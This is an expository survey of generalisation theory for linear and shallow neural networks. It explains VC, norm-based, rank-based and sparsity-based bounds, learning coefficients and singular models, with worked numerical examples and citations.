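# Generalisation bounds for linear and shallow neural networks, and what they say about deep ones

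## Generalisation error, bounds, and what linear and shallow networks are

Generalisation is how well a trained model does on data it was not trained on. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. A close match is weak evidence that the network will do well on new data, because a network with enough weights can memorise its examples. Researchers in generalisation theory try to calculate the error on new data, or at least an upper bound on it, from facts about the network, the data and the training method.

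Nobody has a general way of doing this for large deep networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is on its way, but concede that no unified framework exists yet. Much of what theorists have proved concerns two simpler kinds of network. Shallow networks have only a few layers of weights, often two. Linear networks may have any number of layers but lack the nonlinear step that ordinary networks apply between them. How far a result about these networks carries over to deep nonlinear ones depends on what it states and assumes.

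### Training error and generalisation error

Suppose that n examples z₁, …, zₙ, each a pair of an input x and a target y, come independently from one source. A loss ℓ(z, w) measures how badly the network with weights w does on example z. It might be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, or the squared distance between output and target. The training error is the average loss over the n examples:

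R_S(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, w)

The generalisation error is the expected loss on a new example from the same source:

R(w) = E[ℓ(z, w)]

We cannot observe R(w) directly, but we can estimate it using the error on a held-out test set. The gap is R(w) − R_S(w). Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, define generalisation error as R(w), as above, whereas Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, at one point uses the term for the gap.

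If someone fixes the weights before looking at the data, the gap is zero on average. Training picks the weights for their low error on these particular examples, so this no longer holds. If 1,000 classifiers label the same 20 examples by tossing a coin, the chance that at least one gets 17 or more right is about 72%. That classifier has a training error of 15% or less and a generalisation error of 50%.

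### Three kinds of result

Researchers use the word "bound" loosely for three different kinds of statement about generalisation error.

A worst-case guarantee holds, with a stated probability, for every function in a class at once and for any source of data. Zhao proves the simplest one, for a finite class F of classifiers. For a single classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that training error and generalisation error differ by more than ε to 2e^(−2nε²). Training might select any member of the class, so the proof adds up this probability over all |F| members. Setting the total equal to δ and solving for ε gives the guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in F satisfies

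|R − R_S| ≤ √[(ln(2|F|) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

With 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the permitted difference is 4.3 percentage points for one classifier, 7.3 for a thousand and 9.4 for a million. It grows slowly because the bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. A network with real-valued weights is an infinite class, so theorists replace ln|F| with another measure of capacity, such as the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The resulting bound must hold for every possible data source, including the worst, so it may be far above the actual error. In the extreme it is vacuous, meaning true of any predictor, as is a bound of 300% on the error rate. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) lists problems in which learning succeeds although no small bound holds across the whole class.

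When the number of training examples n is large, the expected generalisation error is approximately λ/n, where λ is the generalisation coefficient. The error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the learner's prediction, which is the average, over new examples, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the probability the learner assigned. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A model is regular if each distribution corresponds to a single parameter value and the likelihood around that value is close to Gaussian. For a regular model with d parameters that can represent the true distribution, λ = d/2. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) sets out these conditions.

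The factor of one half comes from a short calculation. If one example carries information I about a parameter, the squared error of a good estimate is about 1/(nI). The resulting divergence is about half of I times that squared error, so I cancels and each parameter contributes about 1/(2n). This formula describes an average over possible training sets. It is not an inequality, and it includes no confidence level or minimum value of n.

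An exact average gives the expected error at every sample size, for one specified distribution of data. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, include a short proof of the classic case: M Gaussian inputs, one output equal to a weighted sum of them plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and a least-squares fit. Given the training inputs, collected in a matrix X, the errors in the fitted coefficients have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. For Gaussian inputs XᵀX has a Wishart distribution, and the mean of its inverse has a closed form. Averaging gives an expected squared error, over and above the noise, of

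σ²M / (n − M − 1), for n > M + 1

This result agrees with the large-sample formula when n is large. For Gaussian noise of known variance σ², the divergence is the squared error divided by 2σ², so the exact value is M/[2(n − M − 1)] nats, which approaches the large-sample value of M/2n as n grows. With 50 inputs, the exact and large-sample values are 0.0263 and 0.0250 for 1,000 examples, but 0.51 and 0.25 for 100 examples.

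A weakness of the exact average is that it applies to only one distribution. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulations, such formulas understated the error when the inputs had heavy tails and the sample was small. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) found that earlier uniform bounds on the expected error with random inputs covered only the Gaussian case, because of that closed form. Simon and colleagues nonetheless see the field moving towards accurate predictions of average behaviour and away from rigorous worst-case bounds.

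### Networks with one hidden layer, and linear ones

A network with one hidden layer connects M inputs to N outputs through H hidden units. Each hidden unit forms a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a nonlinear activation φ, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. Each output is a weighted sum of the hidden units:

y = Bφ(Ax)

Here A is an H × M matrix of weights and B is an N × H matrix. Older papers count the layers of units (input, hidden, output) and call this a three-layer network. It has two layers of weights, so D = 2.

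Removing φ leaves the linear network y = BAx. The product BA is a single N × M matrix, so the output is linear in the input. It is not linear in the weights, because doubling every weight quadruples the output. Take the smallest case, y = bax, with one unit at each stage. If the target is y = x, then a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 both fit perfectly, but halfway between them, at a = b = 0, the network outputs zero for every input. The error surface has two separate valleys with a saddle point between them, whereas the error surface of ordinary linear regression is shaped like a single bowl.

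That is largely why theorists bother with a network that can compute nothing more than a matrix product. Simon and colleagues count saddle-dominated error surfaces and abrupt transitions during training among the behaviours that deep linear networks share with ordinary deep ones. (A *linearised* network is a different simplification, linear in its weights and still nonlinear in its inputs.)

Statisticians know y = BAx as reduced-rank regression. When H is smaller than both M and N, the product BA cannot be just any matrix, because its rank, the number of independent directions in which its output can vary, is at most H. *Generalized High-Dimensional Trace Regression via Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2017) traces the first detailed study to Anderson in 1951, who applied the model to econometrics. Neuroscientists use it for signals passing between populations of neurons. *Reduced rank regression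 for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for them, describes recordings in which only a few dimensions of one population's activity affect the other population, and the rest are "private" to the first. In the network, A compresses the M inputs into H numbers and B computes all N outputs from those. To turn this into a statistical model one adds Gaussian noise of unit variance to each output, as *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) does:

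p(y | x, A, B) = (2π)^(−N/2) exp(−½‖y − BAx‖²)

### The essential dimension

The matrices A and B together contain HM + NH = H(M + N) weights, but some of these are redundant. Take any invertible H × H matrix G, replace A with GA and B with BG⁻¹, and the product stays the same: BG⁻¹GA = BA. Since G has H² free entries, the weights can move in H² directions without changing what the network computes. Subtracting these gives the essential dimension of the model:

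K = H(M + N) − H²

Counting the free entries directly confirms K. If the first H columns of A are independent, one can choose G so that they become the identity matrix. This leaves H(M − H) free entries in A and NH in B, which add up to K. When BA has its full rank H, no two settings of these entries give the same map. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019) gives the same figure for the dimension of the set of matrices of rank at most H. It also shows that a deeper linear network computes exactly the matrices of rank at most its narrowest width. Inserting more layers at least that wide therefore adds weights but no new functions.

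A network with M = 50 inputs, N = 30 outputs and H = 20 hidden units has 20 × 80 = 1,600 weights, more than the 1,500 entries of the matrix BA. Its essential dimension K is 1,600 − 20² = 1,200. With d = K, the classical formula gives an expected generalisation error of K/2n, which at n = 60,000 is 1,200/120,000 = 0.01 nats. Counting all 1,600 weights would give 0.0133 nats. For a single fitted map with unit noise, 0.01 nats corresponds to an extra squared error of 0.02 summed over the 30 outputs, compared with 30 from the noise alone.

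The prediction of 0.01 depends on the true map having rank r = 20, which means it needs every hidden unit. If a smaller network could represent the true map, the weights would be unidentifiable beyond what G can account for. Conventional theory requires a single true parameter and a positive definite Fisher information matrix (roughly, every change of parameters must change the predictions). *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) states that none of the conventional theory's results apply when those conditions fail.

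### Bayesian terms in one example

Much of the work on linear networks is Bayesian, which means it keeps a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single best setting. An example with one unknown weight w can explain the Bayesian terms. Suppose four measurements of w, each with Gaussian noise of variance 1, average 1.

The prior is the distribution of w before the data arrive, say Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ² = 1. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior by the likelihood of the data and rescaling. For n measurements with average ȳ, the posterior is Gaussian with mean nτ²ȳ/(nτ² + 1) and variance τ²/(nτ² + 1). With n = 4 and ȳ = 1, the mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.2. The shift in the mean from 1 towards 0 is called shrinkage. The predictive distribution for a fifth measurement averages over the posterior. It has mean 0.8 and variance 1.2, of which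 1 comes from noise and 0.2 from the remaining uncertainty about w.

The generalisation error of Bayesian estimation is the divergence from the true distribution to this predictive one. If w is really 0.5, the error is 0.045 nats, against 0.125 for maximum likelihood, which uses the observed average of 1 as its estimate of w. If w is really 1, maximum likelihood has zero error and the Bayesian prediction has an error of 0.024 nats. The Bayesian prediction has the lower expected error averaged over weights drawn from the prior, but maximum likelihood can have the lower error in a particular case.

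The marginal likelihood, or evidence, is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the prior. In the example, τ² affects it only through the density of the observed average, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ² + ¼. At the observed value of 1, this density is 0.239 for τ² = 1 but only 0.040 for τ² = 100, because a very wide prior puts most of its probability on values far from the observed one. The variance τ² is a hyperparameter, a quantity that is set rather than averaged over. Setting it to maximise the marginal likelihood, which here gives τ² = 0.75, is called empirical Bayes. *Generalization Error of Linear Neural Networks in an Empirical Bayes Approach* (Nakajima and Watanabe, 2005) applies this procedure to part of a network's weights.

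### What the results assume

Five assumptions recur in this literature, and each one makes some particular calculation possible.

- Linear activations reduce the whole network to one matrix. The set of functions it can compute is then the set of matrices of limited rank, whose dimension one can count as above. With φ in place, G no longer cancels and the count fails.
- Few layers keep the algebra manageable. In y = BAx the output is a polynomial of degree two in the weights, and holding either matrix fixed leaves an ordinary linear regression in the other. With D layers the degree is D.
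- A true function that the model can represent (realisability) makes the smallest attainable divergence zero. All the error then comes from estimation and shrinks like 1/n; otherwise a floor remains, however much data there is. Worst-case bounds tighten too. If some classifier in a class of 1,000 is perfect and training finds one with no errors on 1,000 examples, Zhao's version for this case limits its generalisation error to 1.0% at the same 5% level, where the general bound allows 7.3%.
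- Gaussian noise makes squared error and Kullback-Leibler divergence the same thing up to a constant. Together with a Gaussian prior on one matrix, and with the other held fixed, it also gives a posterior and a marginal likelihood in closed form.
- Far more examples than parameters lets one drop every term smaller than 1/n. The regression with 50 inputs and 100 examples shows what happens when this is only half true. Many deep networks in practical use have more parameters than examples.

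Worst-case guarantees require the fewest assumptions. The finite-class bound holds for any finite set of classifiers, linear or not, whatever the noise and whether or not one of them is correct. Like the λ/n formulas and the exact averages, it assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from one source and that new examples come from the same source. If the source changes after training, none of the three applies.

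## Worst-case bounds for networks with few layers

Theorists extended the finite-class guarantee to networks with real-valued weights by replacing ln|F|, first with a quantity close to the number of weights and later with one based on their size. Both replacements give reasonable formulas for networks with one hidden layer, but the size-based bounds can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

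Nearly all of these bounds rest on uniform convergence, the method used in the finite-class proof. They hold for every function in the class at once, so they also hold for whichever function training produces. The proof does not need to analyse the training algorithm, but the bound has to allow for the worst function in the class, even if training would never produce it.

### Counting labellings

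An infinite class of binary classifiers can label n given points in only finitely many ways, at most 2ⁿ. The growth function Π(n) is the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on any n points. The class shatters a set of n points if it produces all 2ⁿ labellings of them, and its VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, because they can split three points in all eight ways if the points do not lie on one line, but cannot split any four points in all sixteen. A threshold unit with M inputs, which outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold, has VC dimension M + 1.

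To use this, the proof introduces a hypothetical second sample of n examples from the same source. A function whose generalisation error is far above its training error would probably make more mistakes on the second sample than on the first. The functions can label the combined 2n points in at most Π(2n) ways. For any one labelling, shuffling examples at random between the two samples rarely produces a large difference in error. The proof adds up the small probabilities of such a difference over all the labellings, as in the finite case.

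This helps only if Π grows more slowly than 2ⁿ. A lemma of Sauer's shows that it does: once n exceeds d, Π(n) is at most (en/d)^d. While n is no larger than d, the logarithm of Π(n) is 0.69 per example and the bound does not improve with more data. At n = 100d it is at most 0.056 per example. The resulting guarantee is

R ≤ R_S + √[(c/n)(d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))]

for every function in the class, with c a constant.

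*What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1989) bounds the VC dimension of networks of threshold units. Suppose a network has U units and W weights, counting one threshold per unit. The units can be ordered so that each receives signals only from inputs and earlier units. The first unit can label the n points in a limited number of ways. Each of these labellings fixes what the next unit receives, so that unit can also label the points in only a limited number of ways. Multiplying these numbers across all units gives at most (Uen/W)^W labellings for the whole network, and hence a VC dimension below 2W log₂(eU).

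Their sufficient condition is a training set of size

n ≥ (32W/ε) ln(32U/ε)

If some choice of weights misclassifies at most a fraction ε/2 of these examples, then with confidence at least 1 − 8e^(−1.5W) it will misclassify at most a fraction ε of new ones. The number of examples needed depends on 1/ε, rather than the 1/ε² that Hoeffding's inequality would give, because the proof uses a version of uniform convergence that is sharper when the error is small.

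They also proved a lower bound, but only for networks with one hidden layer. A network with M inputs and H hidden threshold units shatters some set of 2⌊H/2⌋M points, which is nearly its number of weights. So any learning algorithm given fewer than (2⌊H/2⌋M − 1)/(32ε) examples has, on some source of data, at least a 1% chance of choosing weights with error above ε, even though other weights would classify that source perfectly.

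For a network with 50 inputs, 20 hidden units, one output and therefore 1,041 weights, about 2.9 million examples are enough to reach 10% error, and fewer than 312 are too few for at least one source of examples. Baum and Haussler thought the constant 32 in the upper bound was certainly too large. Dropping constants and logarithms leaves W/ε, or about ten examples per weight at 10% error, which matches a rule of thumb that the engineer Bernard Widrow had already proposed from experience.

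### How depth enters the VC dimension

The upper bound for threshold networks depends on W and U but not on how the units are arranged into layers, because each threshold unit outputs a single bit. A ReLU, the activation max(0, z), outputs a real number, from which later layers can extract many bits.

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues turned this into a construction in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017). Suppose a table has 10,000 rows and 100 columns of 0s and 1s. Each row gives the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and the 10,000 numbers serve as weights in the first layer. When an input specifies a row and a column, the first layer outputs that row's number. The following layers extract its digits one at a time and output the one in the specified column. Because the table can contain any pattern of 0s and 1s, the network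 shatters a million points. By their formula it has 13,202 weights and 503 layers, so it shatters about 76 points per weight.

In general, the largest VC dimension of a piecewise-linear network with W weights and D layers lies between

c · WD ln(W/D) and C · WD ln W

for constants c and C. Unless D is almost as large as W, the two sides agree up to a constant. Weights near the input raise the upper bound more than weights near the output, since more layers can process what they store. For threshold units the corresponding figure is W ln W, without D. For activations made of polynomial pieces the known upper bound grows with D². A linear network with a single output, classifying by its sign, has VC dimension M at any depth, because extra layers add no functions. The effect of depth on VC dimension therefore comes entirely from the nonlinearity.

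The construction also shows how pessimistic a worst case can be, because it needs weights accurate to 100 binary digits and networks usually store weights in 32 or fewer. For one hidden layer, D is only 2, and the VC dimension is roughly the number of weights, up to a logarithmic factor. The bound is then vacuous for any network with more weights than training examples.

### The size of the weights instead of their number

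Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, proposed an explanation for why networks with more weights than examples often did well in practice. An earlier conference version, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, gives the main formulas. VC theory uses only whether each training example is on the correct side of the boundary. But training on squared error with targets −1 and +1 tends to push a network's outputs well away from zero. If the average squared error on the training set is ε, at most a fraction ε/(1 − γ)² of the examples can have outputs with the wrong sign or a magnitude below γ.

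Bartlett therefore used a version of the VC dimension that ignores small differences in output. A class shatters d points at scale γ if each point has a reference level such that, for every pattern of pluses and minuses, some function lies at least γ above the level at the pluses and at least γ below it at the minuses. The size of the largest such set is the fat-shattering dimension. With d now standing for that dimension at scale γ/16, every function in the class has a misclassification probability of at most

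(fraction of training examples wrong or with output below γ) + √[(2/n)(d ln(50en/d) log₂(1250n) + ln(4/δ))]

Consider a two-layer network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded. Suppose that the magnitudes of the weights into each unit add up to at most a, and that no input exceeds b in magnitude. Up to logarithmic factors, the fat-shattering dimension is at most of order

b² a⁶ ln M / γ⁴

The bound does not depend on the number of hidden units H, so it holds even for a class containing networks of every width, whose VC dimension is infinite. The proof uses a lemma, credited to Maurey, that one can approximate any weighted average of bounded functions by a plain average of k of them, with a squared error of order 1/k. A modest number of hidden units, which depends on a and γ, can therefore approximate a very wide layer whose output weights add up to at most a.

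In a network of D layers, a⁶ becomes (ca)^(D(D+1)), for some constant c. Doubling the permitted weight size multiplies the number of examples needed by 2⁶ = 64 with two layers and by 2¹¹⁰, about 10³³, with ten. Even the two-layer result was more useful as an explanation than for calculating error bounds. With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, the square-root term reaches 0.99 when the fat-shattering dimension is only 100. The formula did support practitioners' use of weight decay and early stopping, which both keep weights small. Bartlett noted that a sigmoid network with small weights operates in the nearly straight part of the sigmoid, so it behaves much like a linear network. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2000) later improved the bounds.

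### Peeling off layers

Later work on weight size mostly uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random noise. Toss a fair coin for each training input xᵢ to get a sign εᵢ = ±1, find the function in the class that agrees best with the signs, and average over the tosses:

Rad(F) = E_ε [ sup_f (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

A class of ±1-valued functions that shatters the training inputs has complexity 1, the maximum. The link to generalisation again runs through an imaginary second sample. Exchanging an example with its counterpart in the second sample does not alter the distribution of either sample, so the proof can insert random signs into the difference between the two errors. For a loss between 0 and 1 the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

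R ≤ R_S + 2 Rad + 3√[ln(2/δ)/2n]

for every function in the class, where Rad is the complexity of the losses. If the loss changes at most L times as fast as the network's output, its complexity is at most L times that of the network.

For linear functions w·x, let w have length at most a and each of the n inputs xᵢ have length at most b. The best w for given signs εᵢ points along Σεᵢxᵢ, so the Rademacher complexity is a/n times the expected length of that vector. Its expected squared length is Σ‖xᵢ‖² ≤ nb², since the cross terms average to zero. This gives Rad ≤ ab/√n, which does not depend on the input dimension M.

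*Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) extended this to deep networks by removing one layer at a time. Let the network have D weight matrices A₁, …, A_D with ReLUs between them and a single output. Let sⱼ be an upper bound on the Frobenius norm of Aⱼ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) presents the argument so that removing each layer takes two steps.

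1. The last matrix multiplies the vector (1/n)Σεᵢφ(h(xᵢ)), where h is the network below it. The best choice of that matrix gives s_D times the length of the vector.
2. A comparison inequality removes φ from inside the vector, at the cost of a factor of 2. What remains is a network with one layer fewer.

Repeating this down to the inputs leaves a bound of order

2^D · s₁s₂⋯s_D · b/√n

Each round contributes one norm and one factor of 2. The factor of 2 is generally unavoidable in a comparison inequality of this type. These factors multiply the bound by only 4 with two layers, but by about a million with twenty, even if every norm is 1.

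*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) reports that limiting the Euclidean length of the weights into each unit is enough to control the capacity of a two-layer network of any width. Controlling the capacity of deeper networks also requires limiting the number of units.

Golowich and colleagues reduced 2^D to √D. They bounded the exponential of the complexity and took the logarithm at the end. In symbols, with s for the product of the norms and t for any positive number,

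n · Rad ≤ (1/t) ln( 2^D · E exp(ts‖Σεᵢxᵢ‖) )

The factors of 2 now sit inside the logarithm and contribute only (D ln 2)/t. The remaining expectation contributes at most sb√n + ts²b²n/2. Choosing t to minimise the total gives

Rad ≤ s · b(√(2D ln 2) + 1)/√n

For twenty layers, the numerical factor is 6.3 instead of a million. The proof requires an activation that satisfies φ(αz) = αφ(z) for positive α, as the ReLU does. It uses this property to show that the worst case puts the whole norm of a layer on a single unit.

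A 2017 bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, which Golowich and colleagues quote for comparison, also contains a product of norms. These are spectral norms, where the spectral norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The proof chooses a finite set of networks such that every network in the class is close to one of them on the training inputs. Every later layer can stretch a small error in one layer, so the spectral norms multiply. Further factors make the bound at least of order b·‖A₁‖⋯‖A_D‖·√(D³/n), which is useless once the depth D exceeds about n^(1/3), even if the product of norms is 1. PAC-Bayes proofs lead to a similar product, as in the bound that Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) set out to improve in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*.

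Under stricter conditions, Golowich and colleagues removed the bound's dependence on depth. They assumed that the product of the Frobenius norms is at most s and the product of the spectral norms is at least Γ. A matrix's Frobenius norm equals its spectral norm only if its rank is 1, so in a very deep network with a moderate ratio s/Γ, some layer must be close to rank 1. Replacing that layer with its rank-1 approximation leaves a shallow network followed by a function of one variable. The resulting bound is of order bs√(ln(s/Γ)/√n), so it shrinks only as n^(-1/4). It also requires the product of all the norms to stay bounded as layers are added, a condition that Golowich and colleagues call quite restrictive in practice.

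### A network that computes the identity

The product of the layers' norms can greatly overstate how much a linear network stretches its input. For example, a 20-layer network can alternate the matrices diag(2, ½) and diag(½, 2). The first doubles one coordinate and halves the other, and the second undoes this, so the network returns its input unchanged. But each matrix has spectral norm 2, so the product of the spectral norms is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. A bound equal to that product divided by √n falls below 1 only when n exceeds 2⁴⁰, about a trillion examples. The product of the Frobenius norms is even larger, about 1.9 million.

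The doublings and halvings would still cancel with ReLUs between the layers, because multiplying a coordinate by a positive number has the same effect before a ReLU as after it. The network would compute the same function as one built from 20 identity matrices, whose spectral norms multiply to 1. The product of norms therefore depends on how the weights represent a function. Even for the identity matrices, the Frobenius norms multiply to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) make the general point that if each layer has rank r and its nonzero singular values all equal 1, the number of examples a Frobenius-product bound requires grows as r^D.

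Yet a proof that uses only the norms could not do much better, because twenty copies of diag(2, ½) have the same norms and multiply the first coordinate by about a million. Golowich and colleagues proved a matching lower bound. They showed that a class defined by limits on the norms of its layers can have a Rademacher complexity at least proportional to the product of those limits divided by √n. They also showed that limits on spectral norms alone cannot give a bound independent of width.

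Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, dispute how much such lower bounds matter. They argue that these results mainly reflect the scale of the output rather than the variety of the functions. The lower bounds do not cover spectral norms near 1 or bounded losses such as classification error. The objection is good, but it does not tighten the existing upper bounds. To improve on them, a proof needs more information about the weights than their norms.

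### Counting only the weights that matter

Ledent and colleagues use rank as that information. They choose a threshold and split each weight matrix into a part with large singular values (the factors by which it stretches its principal directions) and a part with small ones. They count the free parameters of the first part, which has low rank, and use the norm of the second. An exponent p between 0 and 2, which can be chosen for each layer after training, sets the balance between the two. At p = 0, the bound depends mainly on the ranks, and the product of norms appears only in logarithms. For D layers of width w and rank r, the number of examples needed is then of order wrD², compared with w²D² when every weight is counted. With w = 1,000 and r = 10, this reduces the number by a factor of 100. The theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth, provided that the activations stretch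 distances by at most a fixed factor and that the loss is bounded and changes at a limited rate.

A separate theorem covers linear networks. As p approaches 0, the number of examples needed becomes of order (M + N)r, where r is the rank of the whole map. This is close to the essential dimension, which equals (M + N)r − r² when H = r. Depth no longer makes the bound worse, and it helps when combined with weight decay. The minimum sum of squared weights for D layers whose product has singular values σᵢ is D Σσᵢ^(2/D). For large D, each nonzero singular value adds nearly the same amount whatever its size, so penalising the squared weights comes close to penalising the rank.

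Nong and Ledent apply the same splitting idea to individual weights: they count the few large ones and use a norm for the many small ones. If most weights are exactly zero, the gap is at most of order

√(D · Z/n) + D/√n

where Z is the number of nonzero weights and the formula omits logarithms and a confidence term. Baum and Haussler had a forerunner of this in 1989. They showed that for a threshold network with most weights set to zero, not knowing in advance which ones would remain adds only a factor inside the logarithm. The new result holds for real-valued activations at any depth, as long as φ(0) = 0 and φ does not stretch distances without limit.

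The sparse bound is better for a diagonal matrix, because it counts only the diagonal entries while the rank bound counts every entry. The rank bound is better for a rank-1 matrix without zeros. The 20-layer identity network is a favourable case for both bounds. The table gives the number of examples at which the main term of each bound falls to 1, for inputs of length at most 1 and a margin of 1, ignoring unspecified constants and logarithms.

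| Bound | Information used | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | Frobenius norms, factor 2^D | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky | spectral norms and row lengths | 10¹⁶ |
| Golowich and colleagues | Frobenius norms, factor √D | 10¹⁴ |
| Ledent and colleagues, p = 0 | ranks | 3,200 |
| Nong and Ledent | nonzero weights | 2,300 |

The omitted logarithms would raise the last two figures, since the logarithm of the norm product alone is about 14. Both figures would still be many orders of magnitude below the others.

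Realistic networks are harder to bound. Nong and Ledent trained networks with three convolutional and five fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a penalty that drives weights towards zero. With logarithmic terms left out, their bound and the rank-based one were both much tighter than one based on counting all the weights. They concede that such bounds remain vacuous for large, deep architectures. The first term of their formula helps explain this, because with 50,000 examples and eight layers it alone exceeds 1 unless fewer than 6,250 weights are nonzero.

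### A bound that still needs one hidden layer

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, use a different kind of information, the starting point of training. Gradient methods often leave hidden weights close to their random initial values, so the distance they travel can be much smaller than their norm. For a network with one output, let aⱼ be the weights into hidden unit j, aⱼ⁰ their initial values and vⱼ the weight from that unit to the output. The main quantity in the bound is

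κ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| ‖aⱼ − aⱼ⁰‖

A hidden unit adds to κ only if its weights have changed from their initial values and its output weight is nonzero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, κ is at most the product of the Frobenius norms of A − A⁰ and of the output weights, and it can be smaller by a factor of √H when only one unit's weights have changed. For inputs of length 1, and up to logarithmic factors, the gap is at most of order κ/√n plus a term for the network's initial random features and a confidence term.

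The usual peeling argument takes the length of aⱼ outside the ReLU, using φ(αz) = αφ(z). It fails here because the difference φ(aⱼ·x) − φ(aⱼ⁰·x) does not scale with the distance between aⱼ and aⱼ⁰. Lei and Xie instead divide the difference by that distance and sort the possible weights into shells around aⱼ⁰, each with twice the radius of the one before. Within a shell, the scaled differences have about the complexity of a linear function. Combining all shells and all H units introduces only a logarithmic factor. A separate estimate covers units that have barely moved. The argument works for any activation with bounded slope, and for ReLUs a lower bound matches the result up to a logarithmic factor.

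This is the only one of the three recent refinements that requires a single hidden layer. The proof treats the network as a sum over hidden units and compares each unit with its initial version on the same fixed inputs. In a deeper network, the inputs to the second hidden layer change as the first layer trains. A unit in the second layer can then change its output even if its own weights stay the same, so the distance ‖aⱼ − aⱼ⁰‖ no longer accounts for the change in its output.

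With this restriction, the bound gives usable numbers. Lei and Xie trained two-layer ReLU networks to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, using 13,007 examples, and aeroplanes from cars, using 10,000. The widest network had 2¹⁸ hidden units and about 270 million weights. Of the bounds they computed with all constants included, only their own stayed below 1 in every setting, and it hardly changed with width. Both tasks were easy and had only two classes. Random guessing gives an error of one half on such tasks, so a bound just below 1 rules out very little.

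## Linear networks fitted by maximum likelihood

For the linear network y = BAx, theorists can calculate the expected generalisation error instead of only bounding it. With Gaussian noise, maximum likelihood fitting is the same as least squares. When the number of examples n is large, the expected error is K/2n if the true map needs every hidden unit, and can be nearly twice that if it needs fewer.

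### Weights that the data cannot determine

A model is unidentifiable if different parameter values give the same predictions. The essential dimension K already accounts for the redundancy due to the invertible matrix G between the layers. Another redundancy appears only when the true map has rank r below H, so that the network has surplus hidden units. If a hidden unit's output weights are all zero, its input weights can take any values without changing the predictions, and vice versa.

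A network with 80 inputs, 80 outputs and one hidden unit has 160 weights and K = 159. If the true map is not zero, the correct settings of the weights differ only in how a scale factor is split between A and B. If the true map is zero, the correct settings form two 80-dimensional sets, one with A = 0 and the other with B = 0, which cross where all the weights are zero. The rank of the Fisher information matrix is the number of independent directions in which a small change of the weights changes the predictions. It is 159 where A and B are both nonzero, 80 where only one of them is zero, and 0 at the crossing. The points where the rank drops are called singularities. In a version of the problem without noise, Muta and Imaizumi obtain different generalisation bounds for different weights that all compute the true map, because the geometry varies along the set of correct weights.

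The classical derivation of K/2n assumes that the estimated parameter is Gaussian around the true one, with covariance proportional to the inverse Fisher matrix. At a singularity that inverse does not exist, even after one removes the redundancy that G introduces. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) explain that the maximum-likelihood estimator is then not Gaussian even with unlimited data.

The difficulty remains when the network is described by the matrix C = BA instead of by its weights. The 2 × 2 matrices of rank at most 1 are those with c₁₁c₂₂ = c₁₂c₂₁, and they form a three-dimensional cone in a four-dimensional space. Near any nonzero matrix on the cone, the cone is almost flat and the classical theory works with K = 3. Around the zero matrix, which is the tip, more data confine the estimate to a smaller region, but a cone looks the same at every magnification, so the flat approximation never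 becomes accurate. If H equals the smaller of M and N, the network can compute every N × M matrix, so there is no cone and K/2n is correct for every r.

### The largest singular components

In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) found the least-squares solution and described the rest of the error surface. The solution takes three steps.

1. Fit an ordinary linear regression without any limit on rank, which gives the matrix Ĉ = (Σyᵢxᵢᵀ)(Σxᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹.
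2. Compute the covariance matrix of the fitted outputs Ĉxᵢ and find the H eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.
3. Project Ĉ onto the space that these eigenvectors span.

If the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, this amounts to keeping only the H largest singular components of Ĉ. The residuals of the ordinary regression are uncorrelated with the inputs, so the squared training error of any matrix C is that of Ĉ plus n times the squared Frobenius distance between C and Ĉ. Among matrices of rank H, the one that keeps the H largest singular components of Ĉ minimises this distance.

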